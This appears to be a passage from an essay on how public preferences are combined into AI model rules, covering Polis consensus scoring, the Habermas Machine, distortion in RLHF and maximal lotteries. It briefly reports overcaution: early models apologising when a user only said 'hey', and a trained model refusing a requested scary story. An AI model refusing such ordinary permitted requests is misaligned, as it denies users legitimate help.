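1. It fills in each person's missing votes with the average vote on that statement, and places everyone on a two-dimensional map so that people who vote alike are close together.
2. It divides the map into groups of neighbors. The Americans fell into two groups.
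3. For each group, it estimates the chance that a random member agrees with the statement, using (agreements + 1)/(votes + 2). The added numbers keep the estimate near one half when few people have voted.
4. It multiplies the groups' estimates together.

With two groups, A and B, the score of a statement s is

P(agree | A, s) × P(agree | B, s).

Suppose group A has 700 people and group B has 300. The table ignores the small adjustment in step 3.

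| Statement | Agree in A | Agree in B | Agree overall | Lower of the two rates | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favorite of the larger group | 90% | 20% | **69%** | 20% | 0.18 |
| Equal support in both groups | 60% | 60% | 60% | **60%** | 0.36 |
| Favorite of the smaller group | 43% | 100% | 60% | 43% | **0.43** |

An ordinary vote count favors the first statement, although 80 percent of group B doesn't support it. Group-aware consensus puts it last. The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, says in its definition, *Group Informed Consensus*, that the score should counter the "tyranny of the majority". Huang and colleagues give the same reason for using it.

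The other two statements come from an example in *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) that shows a less obvious effect. Both have 600 supporters, but the score favors the one that most of the larger group doesn't support, because multiplying the two rates rewards equal numbers of supporters from each group (here 300 and 300), not equal shares. Remesh, a platform that the United Nations used for peacebuilding in Libya, scores a statement by its lowest rate in any group, so it would choose the second statement.

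Group-aware consensus also gives people unequal influence. One more agreement from group B raises the first statement's score about ten times as much as one more from group A. The rule still satisfies anonymity because it groups people by their votes, so swapping two people's entire voting records doesn't change the result.

### One grouping among many

The Computational Democracy Project warns that the group-aware consensus score can vary significantly with how an algorithm draws the groups. Blair and colleagues show how much this can matter using ballots from 2,836 voters in the 2007 French presidential election, who could approve any number of the 12 candidates. The centrist François Bayrou had the approval of 47 percent, from across the political spectrum, but group-aware consensus ranked him 11th. It ranked Arlette Laguiller first, although her support was lower (43 percent) and came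 from a narrower range of voters.

The score also becomes unreliable when people vote on few of the statements. Blair and colleagues deleted some of the French votes and compared the new ranking with the one based on all the votes. When more than half the votes were missing, the rankings clearly diverged. When they also imitated the way Polis chooses which statements to show people, and kept only a small share of the votes, statements that had ranked high tended to rank low, and vice versa.

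Each American saw only about an eighth of the 275 statements, so this is a reason for caution about their constitution. But the French test was harsher because an eighth of 12 candidates is only one or two votes per person, compared with 34 for the Americans. One or two votes are little evidence of which group someone belongs to.

Blair and colleagues suggest averaging over many groupings of the participants. Each statement divides them into those who agree with it and those who don't, and another statement scores well if it has support on both sides of most of these divisions. One version adds up how often each pair of a statement's supporters disagrees about the other statements, so a statement does best if it has many supporters who agree on little else. In the tests with missing votes, this version and another that uses the lower of the two sides' support rates produced rankings close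 to their original ones.

The averaging counts the same division ten times if there are ten versions of one divisive statement. Blair and colleagues see some sense in this, since contentious issues attract more statements. But it would let a few people decide which divisions matter by submitting paraphrases, so organizers would still have to remove duplicates.

### From votes to principles

The organizers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. They chose this length because training was more likely to work with a constitution similar to one they had already used. The resulting cut-off score was 0.723, so a statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85 percent of each to agree, far more than a majority.

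Anthropic also merged statements that expressed the same idea, because several versions of a principle would have given it extra weight in training. Participants may have repeated an idea only because Polis had not shown them the earlier version. Anthropic is unsure whether merging was the right choice, since keeping the duplicates might have preserved majority opinion better. Merging also meant that nobody voted on the final wording of some principles. For example, one principle about racism and sexism combines three statements that people had judged separately.

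The finished constitution has 75 principles, and about half of its ideas also appear in Anthropic's version. It puts more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Some of its principles are very general, such as choosing the response with "the most good qualities" or the one that is "most acceptable". A rule that requires 85 percent agreement in both groups is likely to favor such statements, because they contain little to disagree with.

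The final list left out most of the contested statements. The organizers had marked eight of their own 21 statements as potentially controversial, including ones about free speech, marginalized communities and support for democracy, but only the one about conspiracy theories has a clear counterpart in the list. Two opposing statements, one putting the common good first and the other individual liberty, both failed to win enough support across the groups, so the constitution gives the model no guidance on a question that divided participants. A proportional method could have given each side some principles, though the model would then have had to reconcile them.

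The organizers judged each principle separately and, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, left the model to resolve conflicts between them. Under the public constitution, the model should choose the response that is "least scary" and also as helpful as possible. When a user asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on this constitution declined. Participants who wanted a chatbot not to frighten people may not have meant to forbid horror stories.

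### How the trained model compared

Anthropic trained two models that differed only in their constitution. Huang and colleagues report these results:

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 | 22 |

Paid evaluators compared the models' responses, and the gap in harmlessness ratings means they would choose the model with Anthropic's constitution about 53 percent of the time. Huang and colleagues call the difference "only just" statistically significant, while Anthropic's earlier post reported no significant difference. Part of the gap could come from repetition, since Anthropic's constitution uses the word "harmless" six times and the public one had its duplicates merged.

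The model with the public constitution showed less social bias than the other model in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability, age and religion. It also answered some factual questions more directly. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model said it had no view.

However, the model's answers to survey questions were two to three percentage points less like those of Americans in every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to give political opinions. Declining would follow from the principles about impartiality, so the difference doesn't show that the model went against the public's wishes. People may want a chatbot to be neutral even on questions they have strong opinions about.

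None of these tests measures whether the model does what the participants wanted. Huang and colleagues say they had no direct measure of how closely it followed its constitution, and the evaluators who compared the models were not the people who had voted on the principles. Showing both models' answers to the original participants would have tested more directly whether the process worked.

### The Habermas Machine

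The Habermas Machine helps small groups write a statement on a divisive question, such as Brexit or the minimum wage. It does not set an AI system's principles, though a developer could use it for that. *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests with more than 5,000 people in the UK, mostly in groups of about five.

Participants write down their opinions, and a language model drafts many group statements from them. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts. The system uses these predicted rankings as votes in a simulated election and shows the group one or a few of the winning drafts. Participants criticize the result, and the system repeats the process to produce a revised statement.

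The simulated election uses the Schulze method, which resolves majority cycles by comparing chains of majorities. A chain is as strong as its smallest majority, and one option ranks above another if its strongest chain to the other is stronger than any chain back. Among the 23 voters, 12 prefer A to B, 13 prefer B to C, and 15 prefer C to A. B ranks above A because its chain to A through C has a strength of 13, while A's majority over B is only 12. B also ranks above C because its majority of 13 is larger than the strength of C's chain to B through A, which is 12. B therefore wins, as it does under Ranked Pairs.

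The Schulze method elects the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. It is also independent of clones, which is useful when a language model writes the options. It needs only rankings, whereas an earlier DeepMind system combined predicted scores, which must be comparable between people.

Respect for majorities fits less well with the aim of finding common ground. In the color example, the Schulze method picks blue, which two of the five people rank last, over red, the compromise. The round of criticism may help those two, since the system can revise the statement to address their objections, but the rule itself doesn't protect them.

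Using predicted rankings is also risky with majority-based rules, which lack the Borda count's proven robustness to prediction errors. In a group of five, one wrong prediction can reverse a three-to-two majority. The system can reduce this risk by showing people several of the top drafts to rank for themselves.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. Tessler and colleagues also found that groups were less divided after using the machine, which did not happen when people only read one another's opinions. These results support the system as a whole, but they don't show whether the Schulze method did better than the Borda count would have, because the machine differed from the human mediators both in who wrote the statements and in how it chose among them.

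*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* considers whether such a system could ease a trade-off that the political scientist James Fishkin describes between broad participation, meaningful deliberation and equal contributions. It suggests that the machine could in principle mediate among very large groups. With thousands of participants, however, each person's opinion would be a tiny part of what the model reads, and equal votes on the drafts would not guarantee that unusual opinions influenced their content.

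### OpenAI's consultation on its Model Spec

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. In August 2025, it reported on a survey in which more than 1,000 people from different countries ranked possible responses to sensitive prompts. The company compared their rankings with the responses the Model Spec would favor and found broad agreement. It then used the disagreements to draft changes to the document, and adopted some and rejected others.

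The survey checked principles that OpenAI had already written, and no voting rule determined the result. Participants judged actual responses, so they could see what a principle meant in practice. Huang and colleagues regret not having given their own participants such examples. But OpenAI did not commit to any outcome, so axioms about aggregation rules did not limit what it could do. For example, it could have rejected a change that every participant supported without breaking any rule it had announced.

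### How the reasons compare with the theorists' criteria

The organizers' reasons overlap only partly with the theorists' criteria. Protecting minorities was the main argument for group-aware consensus, and it appears in An and Du's list. The organizers merged duplicates to avoid giving some ideas extra weight, which is the concern behind independence of clones. Anthropic also argues in a policy memo that a constitution lets a company disclose a model's values in plain language, which is a form of explainability.

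| Criterion | Group-aware consensus | Schulze method |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Satisfied, but members of smaller groups usually have more influence | Satisfied |
| Majority judgments | Can overrule a large majority | Elects any Condorcet winner |
| Independence of clones | Not satisfied, because extra copies can change the groups | Satisfied |
| Protection of minorities | A small group can block a statement | Three people can outvote two |
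| Strategyproofness | Not satisfied, because a group can sink a statement by pretending to oppose it | Not satisfied |

Practical reasons also mattered, because the choice of software largely settled the choice of rule. Anthropic chose Polis because both organizations had worked with it before, and did not systematically compare it with other platforms. Until shortly before the launch, the team was also considering All Our Ideas and had built a prototype with it. That platform shows people two ideas at a time and scores each idea by its estimated chance of being preferred to a randomly chosen alternative, so the rule would have been close to the Borda count.

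### Who kept the final say

Developers made the decisions before and after the vote. In Anthropic's experiment, the organizers chose the participants, moderated the statements, set the cut-off and rewrote the results as instructions. Anthropic also decided how much the principles would count in training. Its first models were so cautious that they apologized for harmful responses when a user had only said "hey", so it reduced the weight of the harmlessness data. Participants did not vote on this weight, although it affected how the model treated every request that might be harmful.

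Anthropic kept its own constitution instead of adopting the public one. When it released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights. Its staff also wrote the much longer constitution it published in January 2026. Neither that document nor OpenAI's Model Spec commits its publisher to a rule for combining the public's judgments.

Bachmann and colleagues observe that a small number of people still make most of the important choices in AI development. They argue that the public should have a say from the first choice, whether to build a system for a given purpose at all. Anthropic took that decision as already made when it invited the public to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!"

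## Where do proponents disagree about which criteria come first?

Researchers who want developers to deliberately choose an aggregation rule disagree about what makes a choice good. Besides the disputes over strategic voting and equal weights, they disagree about whether to judge a rule by the axioms it satisfies or by how much people benefit from it, and whether a divided public should get a fixed answer or one chosen at random. They also disagree about whether everyone should share one model and whether combining preferences is the right aim.

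### Axioms or welfare

An axiom rules out a particular mistake, such as overriding a unanimous preference. Distortion measures how much benefit people can lose under a rule. It is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the average the rule delivers, over every population that could have given the same answers. A rule with a distortion of 2 always delivers at least half of the best achievable average.

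Dai and Fleisig consider distortion a key idea for RLHF and axioms only one of several useful approaches. In their example, an evaluator likes long answers and dislikes gender stereotypes, but cares much more about the stereotypes. The evaluator's comparisons reveal both preferences but not which one matters more. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, by Ge and colleagues, favors axioms for questions on which people's values differ. Axioms also have the advantage that a developer can check many of them from people's choices alone, without estimating how much anyone cares.

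Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated the distortion of common training methods in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They assume that each person values every answer somewhere between 0 and 1. If two answers differ in value by d, the person picks the one they value more with probability 1/(1 + e^(−ηd)). A larger η (eta) means people pick that answer more reliably. This number is separate from β, which sets how hard developers train the model.

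The college-advice chatbot shows why some loss is unavoidable. Suppose η is 5 and 19.9 percent of students have low incomes. They value an answer about the Pell Grant at 1 and all others at 0. Everyone else values that answer at 0 and all the others at 0.1. Low-income students choose the grant answer over any other 99.3 percent of the time and the rest choose it 38 percent of the time, so overall it wins half its comparisons. The other answers also split evenly with each other. If each student makes one comparison, no method can identify the grant answer from the results, however many students take part. If there are many possible answers, the method will almost certainly choose a different one, which gives an average benefit of 0.08 instead of 0.2.

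The loss arises because choices understate strong preferences. A low-income student has ten times as much at stake as one of the others, but moves the vote only four times as far from an even split (49 percentage points against 12). Gölz and colleagues prove that, with one comparison per person and many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η))/(1 − e^(−η)),

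which is about η/2 when η is large.

Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit. It replaces the reward model with one that predicts what share of people would prefer one answer to another. Developers then train the chatbot against versions of itself, looking for one whose answers no other version's would beat on average. Ordinary reward learning does worse. Halpern and colleagues report that its distortion is between order η and order η² if training pushes the model all the way to the highest-scoring answer.

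| η | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of Nash learning (the lowest possible) | Proved upper limit for ordinary reward learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The last column is the square of the one before it because the two methods compare answers differently. Nash learning compares the chatbot directly with the best alternative, so its proof has to account for understated strong preferences only once. Reward learning compares each answer with a random one, so its proof has to compare the best answer with the random one and then the random one with the winner, and the guarantee weakens at each step.

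The gap can grow much larger when developers penalize the model for moving away from the base model. Suppose η is 10 and 999 of every 1,000 people value a thorough answer at 1, a brief one at 0.1 and a joke at 0. The remaining person values the joke at 1 and the others at 0. If nearly all comparisons involve the thorough answer, the joke wins about 10 in 10,000 of its comparisons and the brief answer about 6, so the reward model scores the joke higher than the brief answer. If the base model almost never writes the thorough answer, training can do little except shift probability from the brief answer to the joke, whose average value is a hundredth of the brief answer's. Gölz and colleagues prove that the loss in such cases can grow exponentially with η, while the guarantee for Nash learning still holds. Their proof assumes that the compared answers differ greatly from what the base model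 writes, and they leave open what happens when the two match.

They apply the same analysis to Chatbot Arena, which also fits a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes. In the worst case, its top-ranked model could deliver about η times less average benefit than another model on the list. The site also shows new and highly ranked models more often, which concerns them because some ways of pairing models remove any limit on this loss.

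Defenders of axioms can reply that distortion relies on strong assumptions, namely that one person's 0.5 equals another's and that nobody's stake exceeds 1. Its recommendations also depend on how people are assumed to choose. If people always pick what they prefer, as the older theory assumes, plurality has the lowest distortion of any rule that doesn't use chance, while the Borda count and every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner have infinite distortion. Gölz and colleagues themselves consider these prescriptions unnatural. Low distortion also doesn't guarantee unanimity. If everyone values one answer at 0.5 and another at 0.3, the first is only 1.67 times as valuable as the second, so a rule with a distortion guarantee of 2.53 could still pick the second.

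The welfare argument would be more pressing if typical losses came close to the worst case. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) offers some evidence from 3,369 people who rated four coffees. The researchers used the ratings to simulate one comparison per person, assuming that everyone chose the coffee they rated higher. This assumption makes η infinite, so the theory gives no guarantee. They used other people's ratings to measure the benefit for six overlapping groups, one of which was the whole population. The distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.28 under Nash learning and only 1.12 when the coffee was chosen at random. These losses are small, but the researchers limited how far any method, including the ideal one, could move from a random choice, which keeps the ratios low. Asking people to both rate and compare chatbot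 answers would show whether the losses are larger there.

### One answer or a lottery

With a fixed list of answers and no penalty for leaving the base model, Nash learning produces a maximal lottery, a set of probabilities that no other set beats in majority comparison on average. We can work it out for the 23 voters and the three answers about assisted dying:

1. A leads B by 1 vote, B leads C by 3, and C leads A by 7.
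2. In a cycle of three, the lottery has to tie with each answer. Against A, it gains 7 votes whenever it draws C and loses 1 whenever it draws B, so B must be seven times as likely as C.
3. Against B, it gains 1 vote whenever it draws A and loses 3 whenever it draws C, so A must be three times as likely as C.
4. The probabilities are therefore 3/11 for A, 7/11 for B and 1/11 for C.

C, the Borda winner, is the least likely answer here. The table compares the maximal lottery with two other methods.

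| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF with β at 50 | 0% | 5% | 95% |
| Maximal lottery | 27% | 64% | 9% |
| A random voter's first choice | 35% | 39% | 26% |

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that a model trained to do as well as possible against its strongest rival gives exactly these probabilities. A developer can therefore get the lottery's properties from training without running an election. One property is a weak form of independence, meaning that removing an answer the lottery never gives doesn't change the other probabilities. In the color example, the lottery picks blue whether or not green is on the list, unlike the Borda count. The lottery also never gives an answer if everyone prefers some other one, because shifting the probability to the preferred answer would produce a lottery that beats the original.

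Many people would still object to random answers on moral questions. Suppose two sisters ask the chatbot whether they should help their dying father end his life. With the probabilities above, they get different kinds of answer 51 percent of the time. One might get an argument for a view and the other a refusal, and the developer's only explanation would be that the answers were drawn at random. People accept lotteries for scarce goods such as places in a popular school because not everyone can have one, but that justification doesn't apply to a chatbot's answers, which aren't scarce.

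A defender can point out that chatbots already choose their words partly at random, so the sisters might get different answers anyway, in proportions that nobody chose. The developer could also draw once and give everyone the result. This would treat the sisters alike, but there would be a 27 percent chance that everyone gets A, even though 15 of the 23 voters prefer C to A. Randomness is easier to accept when variety is useful. Halpern and colleagues suggest that drawing from a mixture of models could be valuable in creative work, where trained models tend to repeat a few high-scoring outputs.

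The maximal lottery is also random less often than its name suggests. If there is a Condorcet winner, the rule always chooses it, so when 23 people split 12 to 11 between two answers, the answer the 11 prefer is never chosen. Giving each side a share requires a different method, such as drawing a voter at random or preference matching. The objection about moral questions therefore matters mainly when majorities form a cycle, and nobody seems to have counted how often that happens with chatbot answers. The thousands of small elections in the Habermas Machine data would allow a first estimate.

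### One shared model or several

A system could keep several answers instead of drawing one at random. Halpern and colleagues describe several ways to do this, an approach known as pluralistic alignment. A developer can train a reward model for each group, then show users several answers, merge them into one, let users pick the model that suits them, or draw from the mixture.

One difficulty is deciding what the groups are. With pairwise calibrated rewards, developed by some of the same researchers, the developer doesn't need to define them. The method fits a small set of reward models with weights, so that the weighted share of models preferring one answer to another matches the share of people who do. For the 23 voters, four models are enough:

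| Reward model's ranking | Weight |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 8/23 |
| B, C, A | 5/23 |
| C, A, B | 4/23 |
| C, B, A | 6/23 |

Together, the reward models reproduce all three majorities (12 to 11, 13 to 10 and 15 to 8), which no single reward model can do. But models with 10/23 of the weight put C first, although only six of the 23 voters do. Other sets of models would match the same comparisons equally well, so the developer can't assume that each model represents a real group of voters.

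Brodkey and colleagues start with groups that the developer names in advance, such as age groups, and train one system that can answer them differently. If half the users value only one answer and half value only another, any fixed mixture gives an average benefit of one half, but a system that knows who is who can give everyone their favorite. People belong to several groups at once, and training a separate model for every combination of ten yes-or-no characteristics would require up to 1,024 models. Their method avoids this:

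1. It keeps a set of answer probabilities for each group.
2. When someone takes part, it mixes the probabilities of all the groups they belong to and asks them for one comparison.
3. It shifts each of those groups' probabilities towards the answer that won. It also gives more weight to groups whose own probabilities would have done better than the mixture.
4. The final system averages all the mixtures it used along the way.

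In the coffee study, this reduced the worst-off group's distortion from 1.28 to 1.08. Brodkey and colleagues also report a drop from 1.36 to 1.07 in a second study, about answers to "Why is the sky blue?", but a language model playing different personas supplied those ratings. They chose their groups partly by looking at a reserved sample of the ratings, so a developer who guessed at the groups might gain less. Brodkey and colleagues also prove that if group membership reveals nothing about people's preferences, the worst-case guarantee is no better than for one shared model. To serve a group that makes up 1 percent of the population as accurately as the whole, the method needs about 100 times as many comparisons in total.

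Several criteria lose much of their point if people can choose a model or get one suited to them:

| Criterion | What remains when people choose their own model |
|---|---|
| Majority and unanimous judgments | They matter only for limits that apply to every model. |
| Anonymity | It applies to decisions about which models to offer. |
| Neutrality and independence of clones | A duplicate model does little harm, but a missing one still can't win. |
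| Strategyproofness | People choosing from a fixed menu gain nothing by lying. Those who decide the menu still might. |
| Explainability | People need to know how the models differ. |

This is a strong argument for personalization when an answer affects only the person who asked. It is weaker when the answer could harm other people, as with advice on weapons or rumors about a neighbor. Such cases belong with the judgments that Dai and Fleisig think must apply to everyone. Halpern and colleagues add that tailoring answers to each user may narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing opinions. A trial could randomly assign people to a personalized or a shared chatbot and compare their knowledge and opinions a few months later. If personalization had little effect on either, the case for one shared model would rest mostly on harm to third parties.

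### Whether to combine preferences at all

Mishra argues that RLHF cannot produce universal alignment, a system that suits everyone. Dropping independence of irrelevant alternatives answers his argument from Arrow's theorem but not his argument from Sen's. He concludes from Sen's theorem that a democratic method can guarantee respect for the private ethical preferences of at most one evaluator, so any system trained this way will be misaligned with every user in some respect. He proposes narrow alignment, in which developers build models for particular tasks or groups, such as a classroom assistant that avoids racist language, and say which preferences each model respects.

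Mishra gives an example in which a chatbot could say that a political party is fascist, that it is not, or that its agenda is complicated. One evaluator prefers "complicated", then "fascist", then "not fascist". The other prefers "not fascist", then "complicated", then "fascist". Mishra argues that respect for individual rights lets the second evaluator decide both between "complicated" and "fascist" and between "not fascist" and "complicated". The resulting order is "not fascist", "complicated", "fascist", and he says that letting one evaluator decide breaks unanimity. But this order respects unanimity, because the evaluators agree only that "complicated" is better than "fascist". Sen's contradiction requires each evaluator to decide at least one of the choices. It would arise if the first evaluator decided between "complicated" and "fascist", the second decided between "not fascist" and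 "complicated", and the second ranked "fascist" first, "not fascist" second and "complicated" last. Someone who opposes calling the party fascist is unlikely to have that ranking. What a chatbot says about a party is also not a private matter for either evaluator.

The faulty example doesn't affect Sen's theorem, but it suggests that the conflict arises less often than Mishra implies. The conflict requires people to have strong views about each other's private matters. A chatbot that answers each user separately can ignore users' wishes about other people's conversations, which fits Mishra's recommendation of narrower models.

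Dai and Fleisig call it naive to conclude from Arrow's theorem that democracy with direct public input can't work. They argue that which axioms are desirable depends greatly on the decision being made. Their argument is a reply to the claim that no acceptable rule exists, but someone still has to decide which axioms suit which questions, and people may disagree about that as much as about the questions themselves.

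Other critics object to using preferences as the starting point. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject the idea that a system serving many people should maximize the satisfaction of their combined preferences. They argue that difficulties such as antisocial and changing preferences require theories that don't treat preferences as basic. An aggregation rule receives only people's rankings of answers, which don't show whether someone prefers an answer out of spite, from habit or for a reason that would persuade others.

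*Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the related argument that people form their preferences partly by interacting with AI systems. Suppose a chatbot gives blunt answers for a year and its users come to like them. They might then vote unanimously for bluntness, and a rule that followed the vote would satisfy Pareto optimality, majority consistency and every other axiom that takes the ballots as given. Measuring how well the chatbot satisfies its users' preferences wouldn't show whether it had respected those preferences or shaped them. Developers could look for such shaping by asking a random group of people for their judgments before they start using the system and again later, alongside a group that doesn't use it.

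Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, proposes looking instead for fair principles, which people can endorse on reflection even though they will continue to disagree about which moral principles are true. That is a higher standard than a majority vote. In the public constitution experiment, for example, people agreed that a chatbot shouldn't be scary but never saw that this would lead it to refuse a horror story. Showing them such results and asking again would be a step towards the endorsement Gabriel has in mind.

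Relying on principles still requires an aggregation rule, because people disagree about principles too. Razeghi also argues that general principles rarely determine how to apply them in a particular case. The critics are most convincing when they argue that votes should reflect reasons, second thoughts and knowledge of consequences. Their case against voting itself is weaker, because a group may still split 60 to 40 after discussing its reasons for a week.

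### Which criteria conflict

Some of these disputes persist because researchers have proved that no rule can always satisfy certain criteria together. These proofs don't show how often the criteria conflict in practice. The suspected conflicts in the table are based on examples or on what researchers expect.

| Criteria in conflict | Status | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, independence and a ranking without cycles, against having no dictator | Proved (Arrow) | Three or more options, with every set of rankings allowed |
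| Strategyproofness, against having no dictator | Proved (Gibbard and Satterthwaite) | Rules that pick one winner from rankings when three or more options can win |
| Always electing a Condorcet winner, against participation | Proved (Moulin) | Four or more options and enough voters |
| Unanimity, against control over private matters | Proved (Sen) | Two or more people who may have views about each other's choices |
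| Pairwise majority consistency, against robustness to prediction errors | Proved (Kahng and colleagues) | Systems that vote with predicted rankings |
| Using only majority verdicts, against unanimity | Proved (Ge and colleagues) | Reward models that add up weighted features |
| Strategyproofness, against average benefit | Proved (Kleine Buening and colleagues) | The worst case, where k evaluators may get only 1/k of the best achievable benefit |
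| Rarely choosing an option that loses every majority contest, against average benefit | Proved (Gölz and colleagues) | The worst case, even if each person makes many comparisons |
| Counting supporters, against resistance to fake accounts | Proved | Votes in which one more supporter can help an option |
| Publishing the rule, against resistance to manipulation | Suspected | Evaluators who care about the result |
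| Broad agreement across groups, against specific guidance | Suspected | Constitutions that include only widely supported principles |
| Random answers, against explainability | Suspected | Moral questions on which majorities form a cycle |
| Personalized answers, against shared information | Suspected | Chatbots that adapt to each user's opinions |
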